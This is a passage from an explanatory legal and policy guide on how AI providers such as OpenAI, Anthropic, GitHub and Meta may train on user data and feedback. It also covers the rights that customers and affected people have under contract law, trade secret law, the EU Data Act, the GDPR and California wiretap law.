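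GitHub's announcement and its legal terms also differ on sharing data with outside AI model providers. In the announcement, GitHub promised not to share the data with them. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, which summarizes the contract, GitHub promised not to share inputs and outputs with them "for their own independent training", which leaves room to share the data for other purposes. Both versions allow sharing with GitHub's corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, and GitHub says that a user's opt-out applies to the affiliates too. Under the new terms, users still own their content, but they grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs unless they opt out.

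### What an opt-out leaves open

Suppose a policyholder who has turned off training in ChatGPT uses it to prepare a complaint against an insurer. The conversation contains a medical letter, bank details and an account of a family illness. If the policyholder clicks thumbs-down because the last answer gets a date wrong, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, despite the opt-out.

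Anthropic may keep conversations that users rate and train on them, and this rule covers personal Claude accounts as well as business ones. Removing the user's ID would do little to hide the identity of this policyholder, whose name may also appear in the medical letter. The stored feedback doesn't include files that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

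Both companies can reasonably argue for keeping the conversation, because an engineer who sees only a thumbs-down and the final answer often can't tell what went wrong. The cause may lie much earlier in the conversation. But this is a better reason to read the conversation than to train on it. A provider could investigate the complaint and still respect the user's opt-out from training. Neither company offers that option, though OpenAI's feedback form does warn users that the company may train on the current chat. For now, a user who wants to report a mistake can reproduce it in a new chat with invented details and rate that chat instead.

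GitHub's opt-out appears to cover ratings, because GitHub lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the interaction data it collects and excludes all interaction data from people who have opted out.

Whether members of a business account can send feedback depends on the provider and the account's settings. In the Playground, the page where developers try out OpenAI's API, a member of an organization can send feedback with the conversation so far, including any uploaded files, but only if the organization has enabled feedback sharing. At Anthropic, the rating button is on unless the account owner switches it off.

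Business contracts can contain the same exception in a less obvious form. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to improve its services without the customer's explicit agreement. A later clause in the same agreement let it exploit "Feedback" without restriction or payment. OpenAI replaced that version in January 2026, but any provider's contract is worth checking for the same two clauses. The feedback clause is harmless if "Feedback" means only the comment that a handler types, but if it includes the rated letter, the provider can use that customer content without the explicit agreement it promised to get.

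Some exceptions apply whatever setting the user chooses. When Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for a safety review, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI runs programmes called Trusted Access for people who do more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, it may train on content from personal accounts to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even when the main switch is off. Detecting attacks probably requires examples of security work. But the people in such a programme may also have the most confidential information to protect, such as a client's unpatched flaw, and they would do better to use a business account.

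Opting out late has limited effect. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that the company will exclude a user's stored chats from future training runs, but not from runs already started or models already trained. GitHub promises to stop collecting data once a user opts out. It does not promise to exclude data it collected earlier from future training, so opting out early matters more there.

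For a single sensitive conversation, a temporary or incognito chat may be simpler than changing settings. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and the ordinary settings apply. Anthropic does not train on Incognito chats, even for users who have allowed training.

### How long the data and the terms last

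Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't delete anything, and saved chats stay in the user's history until the user removes them. Chats on OpenAI's business plans also remain by default until the user deletes them, but the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. An insurer therefore can't use this setting to delete claim files after a month. GitHub gave no retention period in either of its announcements about the April change.

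A retention period is only as reliable as the terms that contain it. Under its current consumer terms, OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that materially harm the user. Other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them, and a user who disagrees has to stop using the service. Pandit and colleagues found a 30-day notice period in all six sets of terms that they read. GitHub has also said that its list of products covered by training may grow. (Whether a company may make such changes quietly is a matter for consumer and data protection law.)

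These changes are frequent. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traces the privacy policies of 11 AI companies in five countries up to August 2025, using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It covers 74 versions of the policies and 115 related documents, such as help articles. Software compared each version with the previous one and found 3,463 sentences that the companies had added, deleted or modified.

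OpenAI's policy went through 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, and Anthropic's 13 between February 2023 and May 2025. On average, each company issued a new version every two to three months. The true rate could be higher because the archive doesn't capture every page. A customer that reviews terms once a year would miss several versions, though many of the edits are minor. Tao and colleagues found that most changes followed product launches or action by regulators, so it makes sense to check again after either.

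The policies were also about 54% longer than those of ordinary software, required college-level reading ability and remained vague. Besides its policy, Anthropic had 24 separate help articles on privacy. Like Pandit and colleagues, Tao and colleagues had trouble with Google, whose privacy policy covers the whole company. They left that policy out and collected only Google's separate documents about AI.

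Research on terms goes out of date for the same reason. The GitHub documents that Treude read in February 2026 dated from 2024 and 2025, and GitHub's new rules took effect ten weeks later.

### When an employee uses a personal account

An insurer can read all of these terms, choose a vendor that does not train on its data, and still have its claim files enter someone's training data. This can happen if the handler finds the official tool slow and pastes the ceiling claim into a personal account.

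The consumer terms now apply to the policyholder's name, address and loss, and to the plumber rule if the handler types it in. Training is probably on. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational AI in which only 7% had opted out of training. If 40 of the insurer's 400 handlers sometimes used personal accounts and opted out at the same rate, about three would have turned training off. Employees who handle confidential files may be more careful than the people in that survey, but the insurer can't check the settings on accounts it doesn't control.

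The insurer also has no contract with OpenAI that covers the conversation. It can't delete the chat, export it, or stop the handler from clicking thumbs-down. By accepting the consumer terms, the handler has promised OpenAI to have all the rights and permissions needed to provide the input. If the insurer forbids staff to share claim files, that promise is false, and the handler has broken both the insurer's rules and OpenAI's while trying to finish a letter.

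If the handler signed up with a work email address, OpenAI may move the account into the insurer's business account after giving notice, and the insurer's administrators could then read its contents. The move brings later work under the business terms, but it can't remove the old conversations from a model that OpenAI has already trained. It may also expose private chats if the handler had used the same account to ask about a divorce or a job elsewhere. The insurer can't get access to an account under a private address.

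Employers have responded with restrictions. Tao and colleagues recount that Samsung limited its staff's use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive company code. Washington State University set more precise rules when GitHub changed its defaults. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for the university's own or sponsored code only through licences that the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan with that code only if they have turned off training and obtained written approval in advance. This is stricter than a reminder to opt out, and it gives the university a record of who is using what. Such rules work better when the approved tool is good enough that people don't want to avoid it.

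GitHub has solved part of this problem by excluding interaction data from repositories that belong to an enterprise. A programmer who uses a personal Pro subscription to work on an employer's code should therefore be protected if the employer keeps the code in an enterprise-owned repository. A small company that keeps its code in an ordinary private repository doesn't get that protection. The insurer doesn't get it either, because nothing in a claims letter identifies it to ChatGPT as a company's.

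## What the law gives each party when the contract is silent

Suppose the insurer's contract with the vendor covers price, uptime and support but has no clause about the handlers' corrections. In most legal systems nobody owns data as such, although the insurer's managers will probably feel that the corrections are theirs.

The owner of a thing can exclude everyone else from it, including strangers who never signed a contract. The law grants that power over land and physical objects, and over a short list of intangible things such as inventions, brands and creative works. A record of what happened in a claims department isn't on the list. One reason is that many people can use the same data at once without depriving each other of it. Another is that a right to exclude people from facts would hinder research, journalism and competition. A vendor that owns the server where the log is stored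 doesn't own the information in the log as a result.

A clause such as "the customer owns all customer data" therefore lets the insurer sue the vendor, but not a stranger who obtains a copy. To sue a stranger, or to sue the vendor when the contract has no such clause, the insurer needs a more specific right.

### Rights in the five records

The likely position for the ceiling claim is as follows:

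| Record | Copyright | Trade secret | EU database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with claim file | Possible in longer passages, for whoever wrote them | Likely for parts of the file and for the vendor's instructions | Not in one prompt; possible in the insurer's whole claims database |
| Draft | Probably none in the model's own wording | Only for secrets that it repeats | None |
| Edit | Possible if the handler rewrites much of the letter | Weak for one edit, stronger for a large collection | Doubtful, even for a large collection |
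| Thumbs-down and comment | None in the click; very unlikely in a short comment | Possible if the comment contains a secret | Doubtful |
| Telemetry | None | Possible, often for the vendor | Doubtful |

Copyright protects the words a person chose, but not the facts or ideas they express. One prompt can contain text with several owners. The policyholder probably holds the copyright in their letter about the ceiling, and the vendor probably holds it in its standing instructions if they run to several pages. The handler's one-line instruction is too short and ordinary to qualify for copyright. Employers generally hold the rights in what their staff write at work.

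The draft probably has no copyright owner. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office says that prompts alone don't normally make the user the author of an output. EU courts ask whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, which suggests the same result. Many providers assign their rights in outputs to the customer, but they may have no rights in an unedited draft to assign.

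If the handler rewrites half the letter, the insurer can claim copyright in the new passages. The edit in the ceiling claim only asks for a plumber's report, and there are few ways to phrase that, so copyright probably doesn't protect it. Even if the letter is protected, the vendor could learn the rule about asking for a plumber's report and express it in other words.

Training involves copying the text, which gives the insurer an argument, though not a strong one. In 2025, US trial courts reached different conclusions about whether training on protected works was fair use. The owner of a US work must also register it before suing, and hardly anyone registers claims letters. In the EU, an exception for text and data mining lets anyone with lawful access copy a work for analysis unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The exception's scope is unsettled, but the insurer would still be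 wise to reserve that use in writing.

Trade secret law is more useful here because it protects information rather than wording. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act apply similar tests. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The plumber rule might fail this test on its own. Every policyholder with a leak gets a letter asking for a plumber's report, so a rival could lawfully work out the rule from a few letters. But a year's 528,000 corrections would show when handlers make exceptions, how much they offer and which arguments they give up, and no outsider could reconstruct all of this. Both laws can protect such a collection even if parts of it are known.

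A company can send a trade secret to an AI provider without losing legal protection, just as it can send one to an accountant, as long as the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. The US Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a company loses its protection when it discloses a secret to people with no such duty. To decide whether the insurer took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, a court would probably look at the type of account, the confidentiality clause, the training setting and the instructions to staff. The insurer should have a good case if it uses a business account with training off and forbids staff to paste claim files into personal accounts, even if one handler breaks the rule. It would struggle to show reasonable steps if it knew that half its handlers were using personal accounts with training on but did nothing to stop them. These predictions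 are based on older cases about suppliers and consultants.

If the provider's terms let it use "Feedback" without restriction, a user who types a secret into the comment box may be disclosing it without any duty on the provider to keep it confidential.

A court can also infer a duty of confidentiality when the contract doesn't contain one. A vendor that receives claim files to draft letters must know that it may not publish them. Such a duty is much less certain to stop the vendor from studying the files to improve its tool, and the answer may vary by country and by US state.

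The EU also gives the maker of a database a separate 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Investment in creating the data doesn't count, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 in a case about the British Horseracing Board's lists of runners. Handlers create corrections by using the tool, so the insurer's spending on their salaries probably doesn't count either. An EU vendor that later spends heavily on checking and labelling the corrections may have a better claim than the insurer. The US has no equivalent right.

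### Possession as the default

For most of these records, then, whoever holds a copy can use it unless some duty forbids it. Personal data law aside, the vendor can measure how long drafts stay open if the telemetry contains nothing confidential. It has much less freedom with the claim file, which may be subject to several duties. Under the same default, the insurer can study the final letters on its own system without the vendor's permission, unless it has agreed otherwise.

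Still, the default mostly favours whoever designed the tool, because the designer decides which records exist and where they go. The preamble to the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) describes the same problem with machines, whose manufacturers can often use technical design to determine what data the machines generate and who can get it, "despite having no legal right to those data".

### The Data Act's rule for connected products

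The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, reverses the default for some data from connected products and the digital services that help them function. Connected products, such as cars, tractors and factory machines, collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. A company that holds readily available non-personal data from these sources may use it only on the basis of a contract with the user, so it may not use the data if the contract is silent. The user is the person or business that owns, rents or leases the product or receives the service.

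The EU has not changed this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the part on AI regulation has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027.

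The member states' June draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would give manufacturers a new ground for refusing to share trade secrets but leave the contract rule unchanged. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* likewise concludes that using a product's data without a licence from the user would remain illegal. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that Germany's law implementing the Data Act took effect on 30 May 2026 and put the Federal Network Agency in charge of enforcement.

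Suppose a food company in Poland leases a packaging machine with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant reads the sensors, suggests settings and applies them when the operator agrees. One morning the packets leak, and the assistant suggests a higher sealing temperature. The operator rejects this and slows the belt instead, because the company's new compostable film melts easily.

The temperature readings and belt speeds are covered as data from the machine. The rejection and the new setting are also covered, because they record a user's actions during a service that controls the machine. The manufacturer would like to train the assistant on all of this data, but may not do so if the lease has no clause on the subject. If there is a clause, it should state the purposes openly. Under the preamble, these may include improving the product and developing new ones. Any later change to the contract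 should require the user's informed agreement.

Even with a contract, the manufacturer may not use the data to derive insights into the food company's production methods in a way that could undermine the company's market position. If the shared model learns from this company how to seal compostable film and is then used to advise its competitors, the company has a serious complaint. Permission to train in the lease would probably not be enough to defeat it, because the Data Act expressly lets third parties that receive data waive a similar protection but has no such exception for users.

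Some of the assistant's records fall outside the rule. The Data Act's preamble excludes information that complex proprietary algorithms infer from the raw data, so the manufacturer may be free to reuse the assistant's diagnosis of the leak. The rule also doesn't cover a conversation in which the operator asks the assistant to draft an email about holidays, because it has nothing to do with the machine. Most small manufacturers are exempt from the rule entirely.

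The insurer's drafting tool is outside the rule from the start. It runs on a laptop but doesn't control how the laptop works, and the same is true of most chatbots and office software. A chatbot that also adjusts the heating comes under the rule only for its dealings with the heating. The operator's rejected temperature therefore gets a protection that the handler's edit lacks, although the edit may contain just as much of the employer's know-how. The difference is hard to justify by who contributed what. It exists because the legislators were writing about machines. (The rules on switching between cloud services reach many more online tools, but they help customers to get data out and don't stop a provider from using it.)

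### Unfair terms between businesses

Another part of the Data Act, Article 13, does apply to office software. It covers terms about any private-sector data that one business uses under a contract with another. If one business imposes an unfair term about access to data or its use, the term doesn't bind the other, and the rest of the contract usually remains in force.

The law presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests, particularly when the data are commercially sensitive or contain trade secrets. A clause that let the vendor train a shared model on the insurer's corrections could well be presumed unfair on this basis. The vendor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the harm was small. It could also argue that the insurer had accepted training in return for a discount, since the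 article doesn't let courts review the contract's main subject matter or whether the price was adequate.

The insurer must also have tried to negotiate. Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises* reproduces the relevant part of the preamble, under which a term that one business offers and the other simply accepts is not an imposed term. A small firm that clicks through the standard terms therefore gets no help from Article 13. An insurer can easily email an objection and keep the reply. If the vendor refuses to change the term, Article 13 may help the insurer considerably, because the vendor must then prove that it did not impose the term.

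The article covers contracts concluded after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 it will also cover older contracts that are open-ended or very long. Consumers have separate protection against unfair terms.

Removing an unfair clause takes away the vendor's permission but doesn't forbid the use. The insurer still needs to identify a duty that the vendor breached, such as the duty to keep trade secrets confidential. The vendor may be just as free to use ordinary telemetry without the clause.

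### What the ALI-ELI Principles would add

The Data Act's rule for machines exists because the manufacturer and the user generate the data together, but it doesn't cover other records that several parties helped to make, such as the handler's edit. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) calls such records co-generated data and proposes rights for the people who contributed to them. The Principles are meant as a model for courts, legislators and parties to contracts, and don't have the force of law. The European Law Institute's *Guide to the ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) notes that a German advisory commission on data ethics adopted their approach to co-generated data in full in 2019.

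The Principles rank four kinds of contribution:

1. being the subject of the information, or owning or operating the thing it describes
2. producing the data through one's own activity, or through the use of one's own product or service
3. collecting or assembling the data in a way that creates something new
4. developing the software, or another part of a product or service, that generated the data

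Insignificant contributions don't count, which probably rules out a single thumbs-down. For the handler's edit, the ranking favours the policyholder, whose claim the letter describes, and the insurer, whose employee made the edit and whose practice it reveals. The vendor's software ranks last, even though the model wrote most of the words.

A contribution alone does not create a right under the Principles, which also take into account the contributor's reasons for wanting one, the interests of the data holder and of third parties, any imbalance of bargaining power, and the public interest, including fair competition. A contributor who succeeds may get access to the data, an order that the holder stop using it, a correction of errors or, in exceptional cases, a share of the profits.

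The insurer would have the best chance with a claim for access. Avoiding lock-in is one of the accepted grounds for such a claim, and the insurer might be unable to switch vendors without a copy of its corrections.

To stop the vendor from training, the insurer would have to show that the training causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and that its purpose doesn't fit the way the insurer came to contribute. The mismatch in purpose is fairly easy to show if the vendor never mentioned training, since the handlers edited the drafts to send correct letters, not to improve a rival's tool. The harm is harder to show, because the loss of one plumber rule would hardly be significant. The insurer would need evidence of what its rivals gained from the whole collection.

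Almost nobody would get a share of the profits. The contribution must be irreplaceable or have required significant effort or expense, the profits must be exceptionally high, and the contributor must have been unable to bargain effectively. A large insurer wouldn't qualify because it can bargain. An individual ChatGPT user can't bargain effectively, but other users could easily replace that person's contribution.

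The Principles also propose a default for contracts under which one company processes data for another. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the processor may not use the data for its own purposes, except as reasonably necessary to improve the quality or efficiency of the relevant service. Even then, it must not harm the customer's legitimate interests or breach its duties to protect third parties. Under this default, the vendor could learn from the ceiling claim that its model applies the gradual-damage exclusion too readily and fix the fault for all its customers, but it could not teach the model the insurer's settlement practices and sell the result to rivals. These uses are hard to separate in practice, but the default is still a good starting point for negotiation because it allows the improvements the vendor can most easily justify and addresses the insurer's main worry.

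### Whether data should become property

In 2017 the European Commission considered going further by creating a property right in data. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* explains that the right would have gone to the business that operated a device. The manufacturer already controlled the data in practice and often kept others from using it. The Commission also hoped that ownership would bring legal certainty and let companies trade data. Exceptions would have required owners to share data in some cases.

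A property right would appeal to the insurer because it would bind companies the insurer has no contract with, such as the model developer. But trade secret law already applies to a company that knows, or should know, that it received a secret through someone else's breach. A property right would mainly add protection for data that isn't secret, where the case for letting the insurer exclude others is weakest.

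It is also unclear whether ownership would lead to more or better data. Patents exist because inventors might otherwise invest too little. BEUC's *Data access and control in the area of connected devices* (2018) argues that data needs no such incentive, because competition already drives companies to build connected devices that generate it in huge quantities. This argument fits AI tools well, since the insurer's handlers would correct their letters whether or not anyone owned the corrections.

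Ownership would also make data harder to use. A single letter contains contributions from the policyholder, the handler, the insurer and the vendor. If each of them owned a share, the vendor might need several consents before it could analyse any of its 12,000 drafts a day. Van Erp and Swinnen (2022), in *The legal status of co-generated data*, look for a solution in old property rules about goods that are joined, mixed or made into something new. These rules might not favour the insurer. In German law, for example, a person who makes a new thing from someone else's material usually becomes its owner, unless the work is worth much less than the material. By analogy, a company that trained a model on the insurer's corrections could own the model and owe the insurer only compensation.

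The most serious objection to giving customers a property right in this data is that providers have the bargaining power to take it from them, and would soon write standard terms requiring customers to sell or license it. Under GitHub's current terms, users already own their content and license GitHub to train on it unless they opt out. A provider today gets only a copy of the data and permission to use it. If customers could transfer a property right outright, the provider could end up with a right it could enforce against everyone, including the customer whose staff produced the data. Legislators could forbid such transfers, but that would be regulating contracts, which they can do without creating a property right.

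The EU chose to rely on contracts in the Data Act. According to the preamble, general rules on access and use are preferable to exclusive rights, and the Act gives data holders no new right to use the data. Extending the Act's contract rule from machines to AI tools would probably help the insurer more than ownership would, because a vendor whose contract was silent would then need permission before training on any correction. A small firm that accepts standard terms without reading them would gain little from either reform.

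## Limits that apply when the records concern people

If the insurer signs a contract that lets the vendor train on everything, it gives up only its own objections to training, not those of the people named in its files. The file on the ceiling claim names the policyholder and a lodger who slipped on the wet floor and sent in a doctor's note. Neither signed that contract, and the lodger has no contract with anyone involved.

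In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects them both, because it covers any information about an identifiable living person. It also protects the handlers, since the telemetry shows how fast each of them works. The US has no general federal equivalent, so people there rely on state privacy laws, wiretap statutes and consumer protection law.

### How the vendor becomes a controller

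The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. As long as the vendor's tool only drafts letters, the insurer is the controller and the vendor is its processor. The GDPR requires a written contract between them that limits the vendor to the insurer's documented instructions.

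Then the vendor copies a year of corrections into the training set for its shared model. The insurer didn't need this training to answer any claim. The vendor chose the purpose, so it becomes a controller for the training, whatever the contract calls it. It remains a processor for the drafting, so it can hold the same letter in both roles. If the insurer never permitted the training, the vendor has breached both the contract and the GDPR.

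An insurer that permits this is disclosing personal data to another controller and first needs a legal basis for doing so. Its contract with the policyholder doesn't provide one, because the insurer can settle a leak claim without improving anyone's model. Consent would have to come from every person in the file, and each could withdraw it later. That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the balancing test described below.

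The new purpose must also be compatible with the one for which the insurer collected the data. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which people gave the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for them and the safeguards. In 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on processors that want to reuse a customer's data. The customer must test each purpose and give written permission, and blanket permission is invalid. The CNIL thought that improving a cloud service could be compatible, given suitable safeguards, but that marketing would be hard to justify. On that reasoning, correcting the tool's misuse of the gradual-damage exclusion is fairly close to the original purpose, while building a fraud-scoring product from the same files is much further from it.

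Finally, the insurer must tell the people concerned about the new purpose before the disclosure, and the vendor, as a controller, must give them its own notice, normally within a month. If the vendor has no contact details for the lodger, it can argue that giving notice would take disproportionate effort, but it must then at least publish the information.

The doctor's note contains health data, which the GDPR bans using unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. The insurer can usually rely on the exception for legal claims when it handles an injury claim. No exception covers the vendor's training, so the simplest solution is to keep injury claims out of the training set.

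### Whether training on chats passes the legitimate-interests test

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, applied the three-step test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024.

1. The provider needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Improving a chatbot qualifies easily, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can count.
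2. The processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. A provider that could get the same gain from simulated tasks or paid raters has a weak case here. Its case is better for learning when users want to be left alone, which is hard to simulate.
3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's. Their reasonable expectations matter, as do the sensitivity of the data and the possible harm. The Board suggests safeguards such as removing identifiers, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and offering an opt-out that requires no reasons.

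Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to support a sister with depression. If the provider explained the training clearly and offered an easy opt-out, it has a reasonable case for training on what the user wrote about their own life. The case is much weaker for what the user wrote about the sister, who doesn't know the conversation exists and can't change a setting in someone else's account. The provider can strengthen its case by filtering out names and medical topics before training. The lodger in the claim file is in much the same position as the sister.

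Meta won the best-known case on this test. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the company from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and in May 2025 the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, saw no less intrusive method that would work as well, and noted that users could object or make their posts private. But the ruling came in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and it concerned posts that, unlike private chats, anyone could already read. Some were also available through search engines. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar urgent request because the Dutch foundation behind it had waited too long. Neither ruling settles whether a provider may train on private conversations.

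### When anonymized data escapes the rules

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, and many contracts let the vendor use "anonymized" data freely. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A statistic such as "handlers rejected 14% of leak letters in March" is anonymous, but a letter without names is not if it still gives the street, the date of the leak and the lodger's injury.

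Removing names usually produces pseudonymized data, which someone with additional information can link back to a person. A vendor that removes names from its training copies but also hosts the originals can easily match the two. Removing the names is itself a use of personal data, so the vendor needs the insurer's permission for that too.

In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. If the vendor sends coded letters to an outside laboratory, the GDPR might not apply to the laboratory, but it still applies to the vendor and the insurer. The court also held that whoever collects the data must tell people about such recipients, even if the recipients can't identify those people.

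A trained model can also contain personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary prompts, is insignificant. The Board expects the developer to document this, for instance with the results of extraction attacks. A vendor that tells the insurer that "the model stores no customer data" should be able to produce such results. If the training was unlawful, a regulator may even order the model's deletion.

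### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, the package of EU amendments still under negotiation, would also amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The member states opposed this at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April 2026 draft that explicitly rejected the new article, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the May draft still left it out. In October the member states restored it as Article 88bis.

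The privacy group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the promised safeguards add nothing, because the right to object already exists. The point about safeguards is fair, but the claim that companies would automatically prevail seems overstated. KIberblick explains that the proposed article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the balancing step. Providers would gain certainty that training can qualify, and probably a stronger position in the balancing, but they could still lose.

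The text is stricter about sensitive data such as health records, which it would allow in training data only if they were there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Injury claims contain medical details because the insurer asked for them, so a vendor that trained on those files could hardly call the details incidental.

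Another new article would put much of the court's approach to pseudonymized data into the GDPR. But according to KIberblick, a company that processes data on someone else's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR. The vendor couldn't escape its duties to the insurer by replacing names with codes.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the camps in the European Parliament still disagreed widely in October, so all of this may change. For now, a provider has to pass the current test.

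### Meta's terms of October 2026

In October 2026, Meta tried to obtain broad permission through new commercial terms for businesses, which covered content from websites connected to a business account. Meta could use that content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" and protect its products, according to *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026).

A physiotherapist with an Instagram business account might link it to a website with patient testimonials. The physiotherapist can license their own text, but can't agree on the patients' behalf to the use of the patients' personal data. Under the GDPR, Meta would still need its own legal basis to use that data.

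The terms were due to take effect on 30 October. The day after the press first reported them, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the permission to its advertising and business products. This may have changed little, since "develop" and "improve" can include training. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta later moved the date to 20 November, then paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions in suits by media organizations, and the UK's competition authority was investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position.

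Advertisers still face the problem because Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl their sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

People in the EU and UK can object to Meta's use of their personal information for AI. Cole describes two Instagram users who shared their experience online. Both gave reasons on a form, and Meta approved their objections. When Cole tried the form from a US account through a London connection, it returned an error.

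### California's wiretap cases

Regulations under California's main privacy statute let a service provider use a business's personal data internally, within limits, to improve the service it provides to that business. Vendors face a greater risk from the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretap law. It lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, so 10,000 unlawfully monitored calls could expose a company to $50 million in claims.

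CIPA is unlikely to apply to the drafting tool, which works on letters that have already arrived. It is more likely to apply if the insurer adds an AI assistant that listens to claimants' phone calls and suggests answers to the handler. Section 631 of CIPA forbids outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. The insurer is a party to the call, so it isn't an outsider. The vendor might be one, or it might count as a mere tool of the insurer, like a tape recorder.

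Courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is an outsider. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the "extension test" treats the vendor as an outsider only if it used the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability test", it is enough that the vendor could have done so. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) traces the capability test to Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023).

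A vendor that promises not to train on the recordings, and keeps that promise, has a strong defence under the extension test. The promise may not help under the capability test, and the vendor would do better to design the system so that the vendor can't access the recordings, for example by running it in the insurer's own cloud.

Ambriz v. Google brought the capability test to AI call centres. The plaintiffs had phoned companies that used a Google product to transcribe calls and assist agents. Google argued that it only supplied those companies with a software tool. In February 2025 the federal court in Northern California applied the test and refused to dismiss the case. Aiello stresses in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that it didn't matter whether Google had exploited the calls.

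Other courts soon let similar claims proceed. In August 2025 one allowed a customer who had phoned Domino's to proceed with a claim against ConverseNow, whose assistant took the order, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). That November, a Southern California court adopted the capability test in Valencia v. Invoca. But Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, note that the plaintiffs also alleged actual use, so their claims might have survived under either test.

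These were all early rulings, in which the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Plaintiffs have done worse once they needed evidence. In Gutierrez v. Converse, a federal appeals court ruled for a shoe company in July 2025 because the plaintiff had shown at most that the company's chat vendor could read messages, and had no evidence that anyone had accessed them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that another retailer won on the same ground after its expert showed that the vendor couldn't have intercepted the chats in transit. This defence is probably weaker for phone assistants, which have to process speech while the caller is still talking.

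Federal wiretap law is more lenient. It generally requires only one party's consent, and it exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026 an Illinois court relied on that exemption to dismiss a claim over RingCentral's AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. The transcription was part of the service RingCentral sold, and the court distinguished the case from ones in which a company had used intercepted calls for advertising. The exemption might not cover training a general model on calls.

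California is also narrowing CIPA. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that the governor signed a bill to end private suits under one provision and asked the legislature to extend the ban to more claims about website tracking. Claims about recorded conversations are still reaching the courts.

### The suits against meeting-transcription services

AI notetakers record everyone in a meeting, even if only one participant chose the tool. The table includes two related lawsuits, one over restaurant calls and one over Gmail.

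| Service | Main complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Recorded meetings without everyone's consent and used them to train models | Core wiretap and Illinois biometric claims allowed in August 2026; computer-hacking claims dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Granola | Captured meetings invisibly and trained on them by default | Filed in July 2026; no ruling on the claims reported by late October |
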